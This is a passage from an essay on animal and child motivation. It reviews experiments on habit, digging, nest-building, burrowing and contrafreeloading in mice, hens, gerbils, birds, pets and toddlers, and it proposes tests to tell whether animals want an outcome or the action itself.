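Four laboratories then ran a joint preregistered experiment and found no overall effect of the amount of training (Pool and colleagues, 2022, *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*). Less stressed participants seemed to become more habitual with training, while more stressed ones seemed habitual from the start. That would fit the evidence Goodman reviews that stress pushes both rats and people towards learned responses. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs testing again.

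People may form habits in devaluation experiments but override them, since most of these experiments give them plenty of time to think. Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, had people practise responses to symbols for four days and then changed which response was correct. The participants learned the new rule easily, but often gave the old response when they had to answer within about 300 to 600 milliseconds.

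A few days in a laboratory may also be too little practice, or the wrong kind. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2024) had participants win rewards through a smartphone app they could open whenever they liked. With this method, longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. The evidence so far suggests that practice can produce habits in people, but researchers can't assume that a few extra sessions have done so.

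A person who keeps pressing a button for a snack she no longer wants may think the experimenter wants her to continue, or she may plan to eat the snack later. Researchers can ask people about such reasons, but they have to rule them out some other way in animals.

### Mice that dug with or without food

In *Sand-digging in mice*, Fantino and Cole (1968) trained mice to dig through nine pounds of sand to reach food. When the experimenters stopped providing the food, the mice kept digging almost as much as before. From this result alone, someone might conclude that the mice had formed a habit or had come to enjoy digging.

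Gordon Allport used the term *functional autonomy* for the second kind of change, in which something a person does as a means becomes a motive in its own right. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living might come to long for the sea itself. But Fantino and Cole found that all the mice dug, whether or not there was food at the other end, so they concluded that their results gave no evidence of functional autonomy, since there was no need to suppose that training had turned digging into an end.

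The mice did care about food, though, since they dug faster when they were hungry and when digging led to food. This would make sense if they wanted both to eat and to dig. But they could also have wanted food and a tunnel, or food and a look at what was behind the sand. Or sand might trigger digging in mice without any learning or goal, and hunger might make them more active. Some of the trained mice may also have kept digging because they still expected food.

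We can test each of these explanations by changing the experiment. If the mice expect food, they should dig less once they have had time to learn that there is none. To test whether they want a tunnel or somewhere to explore, we can provide it and see whether they still dig. To test whether digging is a habit, we could compare mice that have often dug for food with mice that have never done so. But if both groups keep digging under all these conditions, we still won't know whether they want to dig or whether sand just triggers the movement.

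We can separate these two possibilities by keeping sand out of a mouse's reach and seeing whether the mouse will do something else to get it. In an experiment King and Weisman published in 1964, deermice could press a bar to get access to sand for digging. Sand that is absent can't trigger digging, and a tendency to dig wouldn't by itself make a mouse press a bar. If a mouse learns to press the bar when pressing brings sand, and stops when it doesn't, the mouse wants something that the sand provides.

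| What drives the action | Food spoiled | Food given free | Will it pay for a chance to act that leads to nothing else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome goal | Stops | Stops | No |
| Own-doing goal | Stops | Stops | No |
| Double goal | Slows or continues | Slows or continues | Yes |
| Action goal | Continues | Continues | Yes |
| Habit | Continues | Continues | No |

The last column is hard to test because the sand must be useful only for digging. A mouse might press a bar for sand because it wants a burrow or a dust bath, so we could offer sand too loose to hold a tunnel and let the mouse bathe elsewhere. Bar-pressing can itself become a habit, so we should test the mouse soon after it has learned to press, or raise the number of presses needed and see how many it will make.

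We can also apply the devaluation test to digging by letting the mouse dig for an hour, until it has had enough, and then giving it the bar but no sand. If it presses less than a mouse that spent the hour running in a wheel, it was probably pressing for the chance to dig. The rat that always turns right probably wouldn't press a bar just to enter an empty maze where it could turn right again.

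## Do animals want the nest or the nest-building?

A mouse that presses a bar to get sand may want to dig or may want a burrow, and the same is true of any animal that makes something and then uses it. Before a hen lays an egg, she looks for a secluded spot, pulls litter towards herself with her beak, and turns round in it until she has pressed a hollow into it. We could give her a ready-made hollow so she doesn't need to build one, but she might still want to.

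Biologists disagreed about such cases long before anyone offered a hen a ready-made nest, because they disagreed about what makes an animal stop.

### What makes the animal stop?

In 1918, Wallace Craig, an American zoologist who studied doves, divided instinctive behaviour into two parts. The encyclopedia entry *Craig, Wallace* explains that an animal first has an appetite, a restlessness that lasts as long as a certain stimulus is missing. When the animal finds the stimulus, it responds with a *consummatory action*, which completes the sequence, and then it stops searching and rests. For example, a hungry animal prowls until it finds food, eats, and lies down.

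In Craig's sequence the stimulus and the action occur together, so it's hard to tell which ends the appetite. Konrad Lorenz thought it was the action. In his model, energy for each kind of behaviour builds up inside the animal like water in a tank, and only performing that behaviour releases it. A hen given a ready-made nest would therefore still build until she had used up her energy for building.

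In the 1950s several biologists argued that the final act was often not what mattered. Beer reviews their work in *Ethology* (1964). Martin Moynihan, Robert Hinde and others showed that many sequences end when the animal reaches a situation that gives it a particular pattern of stimulation. An animal fleeing a predator, for example, runs until it is safe, not until it has done enough running. These critics replaced the consummatory act with a *consummatory stimulus situation*, which for a hen might be the feel of a finished nest beneath her.

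They drew on experiments by Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt with flies. A fly turns to follow moving stripes, but it doesn't turn when it walks past stationary ones, although they cross its eyes in the same way. The usual explanation was that walking switches the reflex off. Von Holst suspected that the fly compares what it sees with what its own walking should make it see, and corrects only the difference. He and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees and glued it in place, which swapped left and right. If walking switched off the reflex, the fly should have walked normally. Instead, it spun in small circles until it was exhausted, because every correction made the mismatch bigger. A hen could use the same kind of comparison to determine when to stop building.

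Hinde also objected to the idea of stored energy. Nerves don't store energy in the way Lorenz's model required, and different measures of the same behaviour often conflict. An animal may do something more often without spending more time on it, which is hard to explain if both depend on a single store of energy.

The critics showed that a situation can end a behaviour, but not that it always does. We also can't learn directly from either theory what an animal wants, because something the animal didn't want can end its behaviour too, as when a punch in the stomach ends a search for apples.

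### Behavioural needs

By the 1980s the dispute mattered to farmers. Most laying hens in industrial countries lived in bare wire cages, with food and water but no nest and nothing to build one with. Whether adding a comfortable moulded nest would solve the problem depended on whether hens have a *behavioural need* to build. In animal welfare science, this is a motivation to perform a behaviour that persists even when the animal already has what the behaviour normally achieves.

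Barry Hughes and Ian Duncan published a model in 1988 in which both the act and its result affect motivation. Searching for a nest site makes a hen more motivated to nest. Building makes her less motivated, and so does having the nest. In a bare cage she can search but can't build a nest, so her motivation stays high, and she may pace for a long time.

A nest may matter to a hen even if she builds just as much when given a ready-made one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her motivation to nest starts at 10. Each minute of searching adds 1, each minute of building subtracts 2, and having a nest subtracts 4. After two minutes of searching, her motivation is 12. If she finds a ready-made nest, it drops to 8, and four minutes of building bring it to 0. If she finds only flat litter and needs four minutes to shape it into a nest, the building subtracts 8 and having the nest subtracts the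 remaining 4. She builds for four minutes in both cases, even though having a nest lowers her motivation.

In 1993, Per Jensen and Frederick Toates criticised the idea of behavioural needs, which people often defined as behaviours that come mainly from inside the animal. *Recognizing behavioral needs* (Friend, 1989) defines them this way and adds that an animal's welfare may suffer if it goes a long time without being able to perform them. Jensen and Toates argued that all behaviour has both internal and external causes, so we can't separate the behaviours an animal needs from those it merely performs in response to a trigger. What an animal needs depends on its state and where it is. A hen may need a nest site just before laying and ignore the same site in the afternoon. Franks similarly notes in *What do animals want* that the strength of a preference changes with the time of day, the season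 and the animal's age.

Their criticism seems right about lists of needs that are supposed to hold for a whole species at all times. But the original question still makes sense, because we can ask whether a particular hen, an hour before she lays, wants anything that a ready-made nest doesn't provide.

An animal could also need to dig, by Friend's definition, when it wants only the burrow. Hormones might drive it to dig until it has a burrow, and it might suffer if it never gets one, but it would stop digging as soon as someone gave it one.

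Dawkins (1988), in *Behavioural deprivation*, proposed measuring how much a behaviour matters to an animal by what the animal will give up for it. She considered time the most reliable thing to measure. If we halve the hours a hen has for all her activities, and she still spends twenty minutes a day on one of them while cutting back on the others, that activity is probably important to her.

### Hens in a ready-made nest

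In *The performance of nest building by domestic hens*, Hughes, Duncan and Brown (1989) gave hens three kinds of nest: a flat surface of litter, a hollow formed earlier, and the same kind of hollow with an egg in it. They recorded three movements. In gathering, a hen draws litter towards her body with her head and beak. In litter-placing, she picks up bits of litter and drops them over her shoulder. In rotating, she crouches, turns and scrapes outwards with her feet.

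The hens built in all three nests. They gathered and placed more litter in the ready-made hollows than on the flat surface, and rotated about as much in each. Hughes and colleagues concluded that performing a behaviour can be rewarding in itself, and that giving hens the surroundings they would have created isn't enough.

This was a free-delivery test, and the hens went on building, which points to an action goal or a double goal.

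But neither of those goals explains why two of the movements increased. A woman who loves sweeping doesn't usually sweep more because the path is already clear. Something about the hollow seems to have prompted the hens to use their beaks. Perhaps feeling a hollow form beneath her normally triggers a hen's next step in building. The rim may also have put more loose litter within her reach. In either case, the ready-made nest itself prompted building, so a hen who responded to it need not have wanted to build beforehand.

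The hollow also may not have been the nest she wanted. If a hen wants a nest that fits her body closely, she will have to rework one that doesn't. To test this, we could take a cast of a nest she had finished and give her an exact copy before her next egg. If she built much less in the copy than in an ordinary hollow, she was probably building in the ordinary hollow to correct its fit.

Duncan and Kite (1989), in *Nest site selection and nest-building behaviour in domestic fowl*, found that material hens can mould with their bodies and feet is more important for them than material they can handle with their beaks. A hen moulds material by rotating, the movement that the ready-made hollow left unchanged. Her beak movements seem to depend more on what she finds in front of her. Beer had warned that behaviours which serve the same end need not have the same cause. A hen might want to turn and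 scrape for its own sake, and handle litter with her beak only when the litter prompts her to.

Duncan and Kite also concluded that a hen will accept a ready-moulded nest as long as she can still go through the movements of building. This counts against an own-doing goal, because a hen who wanted a nest she had made herself would have little use for one that someone else had moulded. The finding is not quite an acceptance test, though, because the hen could still build.

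When Duncan and Kite let hens choose, most preferred litter to the ready-moulded nests. They may have wanted to build, but they may also have preferred litter for another reason, such as comfort. A fairer test would offer two litter nests, one already hollowed and one flat. A hen who wanted only the hollow would choose the first, while one who chose the flat litter would be giving up a finished nest for the chance to make one.

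### Gerbils, sand and a dark place to hide

Mongolian gerbils in laboratory cages often scrape at the corners for long periods. Researchers call this *stereotypic digging* because the animal repeats the same movement with no obvious result. *Refinement of gerbil housing and husbandry in the laboratory* (Waiblinger and Konig, 2004) describes how Christoph Wiedenmayer traced its development. It begins when gerbils are about 24 days old. In young gerbils, nearly all normal bouts of digging last less than 6 seconds, so Wiedenmayer counted a bout as stereotypic only if it lasted more than 12. Some adults spend over a fifth of their active time digging this way, and a cage four times the usual size doesn't prevent it.

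In 1997, Wiedenmayer tested whether these animals develop stereotypic digging because they need to dig and have nowhere to do it. Some young gerbils got a tank of dry sand, and others got a plaster burrow, two metres by one, with tunnels and two nest chambers but no sand. The gerbils with sand still developed stereotypic digging, even though they could dig as much as they liked. The gerbils with the burrow did not develop it.

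This is almost the reverse of the result with the hens, since giving the gerbils a burrow prevented the constant digging, but giving them a chance to dig did not. Wiedenmayer's explanation was that gerbils constantly want to retreat into a burrow and start digging one if they have none. In a laboratory cage they never succeed, so they keep digging.

The sand worked like a blocked-outcome test, because a gerbil can dig in dry sand but can't make a tunnel that stays open. An agent with an outcome goal should stop once it knows that its efforts are useless, but the gerbils kept digging. Without the burrow result, Wiedenmayer might have wrongly concluded that gerbils dig for the sake of digging. They may have continued because they never learned that the corner of a cage won't give way, or because they couldn't stop trying while they had nowhere to hide.

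Wiedenmayer then simplified the burrow to find out what the gerbils wanted from it. A nest box reduced stereotypic digging only if it had an access tube. Waiblinger and Konig suspected that the box also had to be dark, because Wiedenmayer had covered his transparent burrows with black cloth. They raised five families with a transparent box and tube and five with an opaque box and tube. At 35 days, the young males from the opaque burrows spent less time on both normal and stereotypic digging. Only 12 of the 161 bouts counted as stereotypic, so the result for stereotypic digging rests on very few bouts.

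Their next experiment was more convincing. They built a dark burrow that fits inside a standard cage, gave it to twelve families, and gave eight other families transparent boxes of the same floor area. The young gerbils with dark burrows spent 0.13% of the observation time digging stereotypically, compared with 2.96% for the others. When the gerbils in the first experiment could choose between the two kinds of burrow, nineteen out of twenty clearly preferred the dark one. They slept in it and used the transparent one mostly for eating, storing food and relieving themselves.

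Eleven of the twelve sets of parents carried their pups into the dark burrows within an hour, and the last did so within two. The cages contained only a few centimetres of wood chips, so the gerbils couldn't have dug their own burrow, which makes this close to an acceptance test. They took a burrow they hadn't dug, and young gerbils that had one dug less. In the table of tests, that combination matches an outcome goal, here a dark place at the end of a tunnel.

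The gerbils might still enjoy a little digging. The young males with dark burrows did dig in short, normal bouts. Wiedenmayer gave his gerbils either sand or a burrow, but not both. If a gerbil had both and kept digging in the sand, we would have some reason to think it likes to dig.

These experiments also concern how stereotypic digging starts, which may not tell us how to stop it. A gerbil that has dug in the same corner for months may continue out of habit. In one colony of 17 adult breeding pairs, all of which already dug in the corners, staff added opaque tubes to the dark nest boxes. The corner digging increased and stayed higher for the twelve weeks of the study. The tubes were loose, which may have made them poor tunnels, but the result is a reason not to assume that a burrow will stop established digging just because it can prevent the habit from forming.

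### Mice that kept burrowing

In *Studies on the motivation for burrowing by laboratory mice*, Sherwin, Haug and colleagues (2004) compared an intact burrow with a destroyed one. They put eight mice, one at a time, in a start cage connected to two compartments of peat. Each mouse could enter first only one compartment, then only the other, so it had a chance to burrow in both. The researchers then destroyed the burrows in one compartment and opened both.

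The mice now had a burrow, but they spent as long burrowing as in the earlier phases, in more bouts, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two compartments. If the mice wanted a burrow, they should have dug less than before. If they wanted one in each compartment, they should have dug mainly where the old one was gone. The researchers concluded that burrowing is a behavioural need, although they described the evidence as "preliminary".

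The design has an advantage over the hen experiment because the mouse had dug the intact burrow itself. Even a mouse that wanted a burrow of its own making already had one, so if it kept digging, it wanted something else.

The mouse may have wanted a bigger burrow. A path is clear once the last leaf is gone, but a burrow can always be made bigger, and a mouse may never regard it as finished. If someone extends her house every year because she keeps wanting more rooms, she is hardly building for the sake of building. To test this, we could let mice dig until they run out of peat, or give them a burrow much larger than any they would make, and see whether they still try to dig.

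Eight mice are also too few to show that the state of the burrow made no difference. Suppose we count how many mice dug more beside the destroyed burrow. If the burrow's state doesn't matter, each mouse has an even chance of doing so, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to one is 18 in 256, or about 7%. Even seven mice out of eight would therefore not be a significant difference by the usual 5% standard. Comparing digging times is more sensitive, but it could still miss a moderate preference.

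In a second experiment, Sherwin and colleagues made mice work for access to a cage of burrowing material and gradually increased the work required. The five mice kept working for access. Researchers describe such results with a *demand function*, which shows how much an animal obtains at each level of required work. To use invented numbers, if a mouse makes ten visits when each takes 10 presses, and nine when each takes 20, its total effort rises from 100 presses to 180. If it made only five visits at 20 presses each, its effort would stay at 100, and we would conclude that the visits mattered less to it. The actual demand function suggested that the mice were highly motivated.

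But the mice, like the deermice that pressed a bar for sand, may have been working to get a burrow rather than the chance to dig. They also lived in groups, and a mouse that works to enter another cage may partly want to get away from the others.

Mice probably do care about the burrow. Bonorand and colleagues kept mice in pairs with either material for building underground shelters or artificial shelters such as a red plastic house. The mice spent the most time underground in deep bedding and the least inside the plastic house. When they could choose between shelters, they strongly preferred the deep bedding, and they seemed to care most that a shelter was dark and below ground. People have often noticed that mice burrow even when they have plastic houses and tunnels. The mice might want to burrow for its own sake, or a plastic house might be a poor substitute for a burrow.

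Gerbils and mice may differ less than the conclusions suggest. Wiedenmayer and his successors measured long bouts of scraping at a cage, while Sherwin and colleagues measured ordinary burrowing in peat. A gerbil with a dark burrow and deep peat might dig in the peat every day, and a mouse with a good burrow and nothing to dig in might not scrape at the corners of its cage. To compare the two species properly, researchers would have to test both in the same four kinds of cage: one with a burrow, one with peat, one with both and one with neither.

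### Nesting sows and dustbathing hens

A sow with enough space starts building a nest about a day before she gives birth. She roots out a hollow and carries grass and branches to it. Sows on bare concrete make some of the same movements, pawing and rooting at the floor. Arey, Petchey and Fowler reported in 1991 that sows given a ready-made straw nest still built. Like the hens, they may have found the nest unsatisfactory, or the straw may have prompted them to handle it.

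Jensen suggested in 1993 that hormonal changes before birth set off the first stage, rooting and walking, while the second stage, carrying and arranging, depends more on what the sow finds around her. If that is right, we can't give one answer for the whole of nest-building. A ready-made nest might shorten the second stage without changing the first.

Dustbathing gives clearer evidence that an animal can be motivated to act without getting the usual benefit. A hen lies in loose litter, tosses it through her feathers and shakes it out, which helps keep her plumage in good condition. In 1999 Vestergaard and colleagues studied chicks with a genetic defect that left them without feathers. These chicks also dustbathed, and did so more after a period when they couldn't. They had no plumage to clean, so clean plumage can't have been what ended their dustbaths. They might still have wanted some other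 result, such as relief from an itch.

Hens on wire floors sometimes perform the whole dustbathing sequence without litter. The movements alone don't seem to satisfy them, because they still tend to dustbathe when they get litter. So they may not have the extreme action goal that their behavior suggests. Perhaps they want to feel the litter on their skin as they move, like the woman who needs leaves that rustle.

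Widowski and Duncan found in 2000 that hens would push through a weighted door to reach a dustbath, but didn't reliably push harder after going without one. They suggested that hens may dustbathe because it is pleasant rather than because they suffer without it. Fraser and Duncan had already discussed this possibility in *'Pleasures', 'pains' and animal welfare*, where they considered treating pleasure and suffering as two separate scales instead of opposite ends of one. An animal that can't do something it wants to do for its own sake may therefore be missing a pleasure. That is a reason to let the animal do it, though perhaps a less urgent one than ending distress.

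### What to put in the cage

The goals call for different housing, at least as far as the nest or burrow is concerned.

| What the animal wants | A ready-made nest and nothing to build with | Material that never holds its shape | Material it can make into a nest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nest (outcome goal) | Satisfies it | Does not | Satisfies it, after some work |
| To build (action goal) | Does not | Satisfies it | Satisfies it |
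| Both (double goal) | Half satisfies it | Half satisfies it | Satisfies it |
| A nest it has built itself (own-doing goal) | Does not | Does not | Satisfies it |

The last column suggests that people who keep animals can often act before anyone knows what the animals want. Deep bedding that holds a tunnel gives a mouse both a burrow and the chance to dig one, and litter that a hen can shape gives her both a nest and the chance to build it. These materials fail only if the animal can't finish the burrow or nest, or needs somewhere to hide before it has had time to dig.

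A ready-made burrow is a reasonable choice for gerbils because there is direct evidence that it prevents a problem that sand doesn't. Waiblinger and Konig found no difference in the stress hormone cortisol between gerbils with dark burrows and gerbils with transparent ones, though levels varied so much between animals that they could have missed a difference. The case for the dark burrow therefore rests on what the gerbils do and choose, not on a measured drop in stress.

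European Union rules already require farmers to supply more than outcomes. Cages for laying hens must contain litter for pecking and scratching as well as a nest, and farmers must give sows nesting material in the week before they give birth, unless the slurry system can't handle it. In laboratories, deep bedding adds cost, makes hygiene harder, and hides the animals from technicians who need to check on them. Waiblinger and Konig's burrow has a lid that staff can lift to see the gerbils, but it gives the gerbils nothing to dig. Adding a tray of damp sand deep enough to hold a tunnel would show whether gerbils that already have a dark burrow still dig.

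## Why do some animals and children prefer to do what would be done for them?

An animal that already has a burrow gives up only effort when it digs in a tray of sand. It would be more surprising if an animal chose the chance to dig a burrow over a finished one. Animals sometimes make a similar choice with food. In 1963, G. D. Jensen reported that rats would press a bar for food pellets even though they could take free pellets from a dish. Researchers call working for something that is also available for free *contrafreeloading*.

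Contrafreeloading experiments are choice tests. In the table of tests, an agent with only an outcome goal takes what is free, while an agent with any of the other three goals does the work. A rat that presses a bar for food it could take from a dish therefore seems to want something besides food. But it may still want only outcomes, if pressing gets it something that the dish doesn't.

Jensen's rats had already earned food by pressing, and their preference for the bar varied with how many rewarded presses they had made. A well-trained rat may like the bar because it has often led to food, or may be wary of a dish it has never eaten from. But untrained animals also contrafreeload, according to a review by Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997), *Free food or earned food?* They found that animals do it less when they are hungrier or the work is harder, and most when the work brings a moderate amount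 of new stimulation.

### Does the work buy information?

Inglis and colleagues argued that animals work for food even when they have a free dish in order to keep track of other places where they may need to feed later. In the wild, the best source of food can run out without warning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bird has a dish of free food and two patches of ground where it could dig. One patch would give it 40 grubs a day and the other 10, but the bird doesn't know which is which. There is a one-in-ten chance that the dish will be empty tomorrow. If it is, the bird can expect 25 grubs if it picks a patch at random, or 40 if it knows which is better. Knowing is therefore worth 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 grubs today. The bird should make a test dig if the eating time it loses is worth one grub, but stay at the dish if it is so hungry that the delay is as bad as losing three.

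This would explain why hungry animals contrafreeload less. The idea that animals enjoy the work would explain it too, since a hungry animal has less time for enjoyment. Alex Kacelnik made a similar criticism in 1987 of an experiment in which hungry starlings worked less for their food.

The review also explains why contrafreeloading might have evolved, but a bird that just likes to dig would gather the same information.

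Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999), in *Contrafreeloading in Starlings*, tested the information explanation more directly. They gave eight starlings a dish of turkey crumbs and a second dish with 50 grams of crumbs mixed into 400 grams of sand. A plastic sheet covered the sand, and the birds had to pierce it and probe for the food. They ate more from the first dish when the sheet was transparent, but more from the sand when it was opaque. Björn Forkman had already found the same pattern in gerbils.

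Probing took the same effort under both sheets, so a starling that liked probing should have done it equally under each. Bean and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that the birds found the work itself rewarding. But the birds may have enjoyed searching, which is hard to do when the food is in plain view. Similarly, someone who loves crosswords doesn't enjoy copying out the solution, even though both involve writing the same letters.

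Information loses its value once you have it, but searching can remain enjoyable. The starlings worked for their food throughout four days of testing, even though they got the same mixture every day. The researchers suggested that the birds needed to keep checking because their own feeding changed what was left, but also pointed out that the birds would have had to notice a change of less than a gram in a 450-gram dish.

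In a second experiment, twelve other starlings had an hour a day with four dishes, each with a different coloured rim. One held only crumbs, one a quarter crumbs, one an eighth crumbs and one only sand. After three days, the researchers took away the best dish, filled the other three with plain sand and watched where each bird probed first. Nine of the twelve went to the dish that had been second best, as did nine of eleven when the researchers repeated the test. The birds had learned something about which dishes held more food. But those that had worked more for their food didn't do significantly better, and birds that worked less because they were hungry still chose well.

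The experiment used so few birds that it could have missed a real difference. But if a starling learns all it needs to know from a few pecks, the wish for information explains only those pecks.

The information explanation is also hard to test because it can explain opposite results. Forkman found that gerbils contrafreeloaded less when the quality of the food sources kept changing, which he attributed to information about such sources soon going out of date. Bean and colleagues pointed out that if the gerbils had worked less when the sources stayed the same, that could have been explained by their having nothing left to learn.

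A better test would give the animal the information without making it search. We could cover the sand with an opaque sheet whose colour shows exactly how much food is underneath. Once the starlings have learned what each colour means, a bird would still have a reason to probe if it enjoys searching, but not if it only wants to know about the food.

### Parrots and lidded cups

In an experiment published in 2022, eight kea, unusually playful parrots from New Zealand, chose between two transparent cups. Some cups had a lid that the bird had to pop off. An experimenter showed each bird the food before putting it in the cups, so the birds had little to find out. The kea liked cubes of beef fat best, then hazelnuts, then sultanas.

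Each bird did 36 trials in each of three contrafreeloading conditions. In the *calculated* condition, the better food was under the lid. Every kea chose the lidded cup on more than 83% of these trials, but an agent that cares only about food would do the same if lids are easy to remove. In the *super* condition, the better food was in the open cup, so a bird that chose the lidded cup gave up food it preferred. No bird chose that cup on more than 17% of these trials.

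Only the *classic* condition, with the same food in both cups, was a choice test as defined here. Individual kea chose the lidded cup on 39% to 50% of these trials. The paper's summary describes this as chance, and no single bird differed significantly from chance. But the group's rate, about 44%, was slightly and significantly below chance.

A bird that wanted only food and found lids a nuisance should have chosen the open cup nearly every time. The kea didn't, but they didn't prefer the closed cup either. They may have enjoyed popping lids just enough to make up for the effort, or they may have found the lids so easy to pop that they hardly cared which cup they got.

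Before any other trials, the researchers also let the birds choose between two empty cups, one with a lid and one without. This works as a blocked-outcome test because a bird could pop the lid but could see that there was no food under it. All eight kea chose the lidded cup at least half the time, and the group showed a significant preference for it. So popping a lid seems to have some appeal by itself, though perhaps only because it was new and the other cup gave the birds nothing to do.

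Passing up food to pop an empty cup is stronger evidence that a bird prefers to act. Three kea did this on at least half of the trials in which the free food was a sultana, and one of them, Bruce, did it on two-thirds. But Bruce has no upper beak and often left food uneaten after opening a cup, perhaps because he found the food hard to handle. He may therefore have given up very little by passing up the sultana.

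When kea could choose between free food and an empty lidded cup, they usually took the food. This counts against the idea that they wanted only food they had obtained by their own efforts, because then they would have had no use for the free food. Their choices fit better with two goals, a strong desire for food and a weak desire to pop lids.

Some Grey parrots had already done the same tasks. One of the four birds chose the lidded cup on 87% of classic trials, while the other three did so on 26% to 36%. The bird that preferred lids may have had a double goal, or may have wanted food and also wanted to get it for itself. We could tell which by letting it eat its fill from an open cup and then offering it empty lidded cups. If it likes popping lids, it should pop them anyway, but if it wants to earn its food, it has no reason to. (It might also find food tastier after some effort, in which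 case it wants a better meal.)

The birds also chose between half a walnut in its shell and half a walnut without. All eight kea strongly preferred the nut without the shell, but two of the five Grey parrots preferred to crack the shell. Grey parrots crack nuts in the wild, while nuts are not a large part of the kea's diet. If the birds simply liked to work for food, the kind of work shouldn't matter. The researchers had proposed that parrots contrafreeload when they treat a task as play. The results are compatible with that if different parrots play at different things.

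### Do most species prefer to work?

People often describe contrafreeloading as something nearly all animals do, with cats as the exception. In Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food*, 17 pet cats completed ten trials at home with food on a tray and the same amount in a puzzle they had to scoop it out of with their paws. No cat ate more from the puzzle than from the tray. Delgado and colleagues classified four cats as willing to contrafreeload, five as weak contrafreeloaders and eight as freeloaders. But the four willing cats ate most of the food from both sources, so they may just have wanted more to eat.

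Dogs behaved similarly. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference*, had the owners of 38 dogs put half of each meal on a tray and hide the other half in the fabric of a "snuffle mat". Over about ten meals, only one dog went to the mat first at least eight times out of ten, the threshold for counting as preferring it. Thirty dogs went to the mat first at least once, and the researchers called them "willing".

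Even the one dog's preference is weak evidence, because a dog choosing at random would have about a 5.5% chance (56/1,024) of going to the mat first at least eight times out of ten. Among 38 such dogs, we would expect about two to do so. A willing dog that went to the mat first once in ten meals may only have passed it on the way to the tray, since a sniff or a touch counted as a first choice.

Van Zeeland, Schoemaker and Lumeij (2023), in *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage*, studied 21 Grey parrots from a Dutch sanctuary, ten of which habitually plucked or damaged their own feathers. For four weeks, each bird could eat pellets from two bowls or pick them out of holes in two plastic pipes. The healthy birds got 39% of their food from the pipes, and the feather-damaging birds got 21%. Van Zeeland and colleagues say that all the birds contrafreeloaded, but also report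 that six took less than five grams a day from the pipes or didn't use them at all. Five of those six were feather-damaging birds.

The researchers concluded that parrots have a behavioural need to forage, even when they have food. The healthy birds' behaviour fits that, since most ate from a bowl first and turned to the pipes later. But each bowl held 60 grams and the birds ate an average of 68 grams a day, so they often emptied the upper bowl, which they liked best. Because they preferred to feed high in the cage, they may then have found the hanging pipe more convenient than the bowl near the floor. They also had little else to do. Keeping the upper bowl full and giving the birds something else to manipulate could show whether they wanted to forage or just to be occupied.

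Budgerigars showed no overall preference between food that was easier to reach and food that was harder to reach. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, offered twelve birds pairs of containers. The food was either uncovered, under wood shavings, or under shavings and plastic wrap. When the birds had not been deprived of food, they went first to the harder container 31 times and to the easier one 25 times, a difference well within chance. In some of these choices, both containers required work.

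Tao and colleagues nevertheless classed half the birds as strong contrafreeloaders because they spent more than half their feeding time at the harder container. Time is a poor measure of preference because harder containers take longer to open. Birds spent time at the hardest container in 99 trials and failed to get any food from it in 56. A bird may spend a long time at a container because it is bad at removing the plastic wrap, rather than because it prefers to work for its food.

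Rothkoff and colleagues summarise the earlier research in a table of 21 kinds of animal, including humans. Nine had never been tested for a preference for working. Of the other twelve, eight had only positive results, three (rats, pigs and chickens) had mixed results, and cats had only negative ones. Yet the eight include kea, which chose free food slightly more often when the food was the same, and Grey parrots, only one of which clearly preferred lidded cups. So most of the species tested will do some work while free food is available, but there is good evidence that only a minority prefer to work.

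We learn little about an animal's goals from seeing it do some work, because it may have wandered over to the wrong dish or may prefer to eat in two places. To find out how much an animal values the work, we can make the free food slightly better and see when the animal stops working, as in the super condition for the kea.

### "Let me do it"

Toddlers often insist on doing things themselves, even when someone has already done them. A father puts the last block on a tower, and his two-year-old daughter takes it off and puts it back herself. Geppert and Küster (1983) studied how this wish to do things oneself emerges and described it as a precursor of achievement motivation, the desire to do well at things.

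The girl seems to have an own-doing goal. If she had only wanted a tower, she would have had no reason to touch the finished one. In the table of tests, an agent with an own-doing goal stops after free delivery, but that assumes it can't undo what someone else has done. The woman with the garden path could scatter the leaves and sweep them up again, although she might feel that this was cheating, which the girl evidently doesn't.

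But she may just like stacking blocks, and that block may have been the only one within reach. We could give her a spare block and another unfinished tower. If she likes stacking, she should be happy to use the spare block, but if she wants to be the one who finished her own tower, she should still take her father's block off. Or she may object to other people touching her things, in which case she should be as upset when he takes a block away as when he adds one.

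Perhaps she is trying to get better at building. If so, she should mind less about help with things she can already do easily. If she wants credit, she should care less when nobody is watching, or when her father tells everyone she built the whole tower. In both cases she wants an outcome, and building the tower herself is a way to get it.

Very young children may not be acting for a result. In an experiment described by Medical Xpress (2008), children of different ages preferred whichever cartoon they had seen less often, but only the older ones did what would get it. The researchers thought that children begin to act on the current value of an outcome between about two and three years old. An eighteen-month-old who insists on pressing the lift button herself may therefore like pressing it, or press it out of habit, without wanting to be the one who makes the lift come. We could test this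 by disconnecting the button. If she wanted to make the lift come, she should lose interest once she learns that the button no longer works.

Older children can find help discouraging. *Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) reports three experiments with 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine. In the first, the children did six puzzles and were told they had got three right, whatever their real score. Each child was then told that the researcher had decided they needed the correct answer to the seventh puzzle, a hint or no help. Across the three experiments, the children who received help felt less competent and liked the task less, though the effects were modest. In the third experiment, they also sought fewer challenges.

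The children never had a choice, so the experiments don't show that they wanted to do the puzzles themselves. But the experiments do suggest another reason a child might refuse help, which is that being helped makes her feel that others think she isn't good at something. A child who refuses help for that reason should be happy to accept it if she knows the computer gives it out at random.

A hint leaves a child to find the answer, so a child who wants to solve the puzzle herself should mind a hint less than being told the answer. In Sierksma and Brummelman's study, children disliked getting the answer more than getting a hint, but the two kinds of help had largely similar effects on how competent they felt and how much they liked the task. Children were also more likely to misreport the help they had received when they had been given the answer, which suggests that they cared about how they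 looked to others.

### What adults will pay to do it themselves

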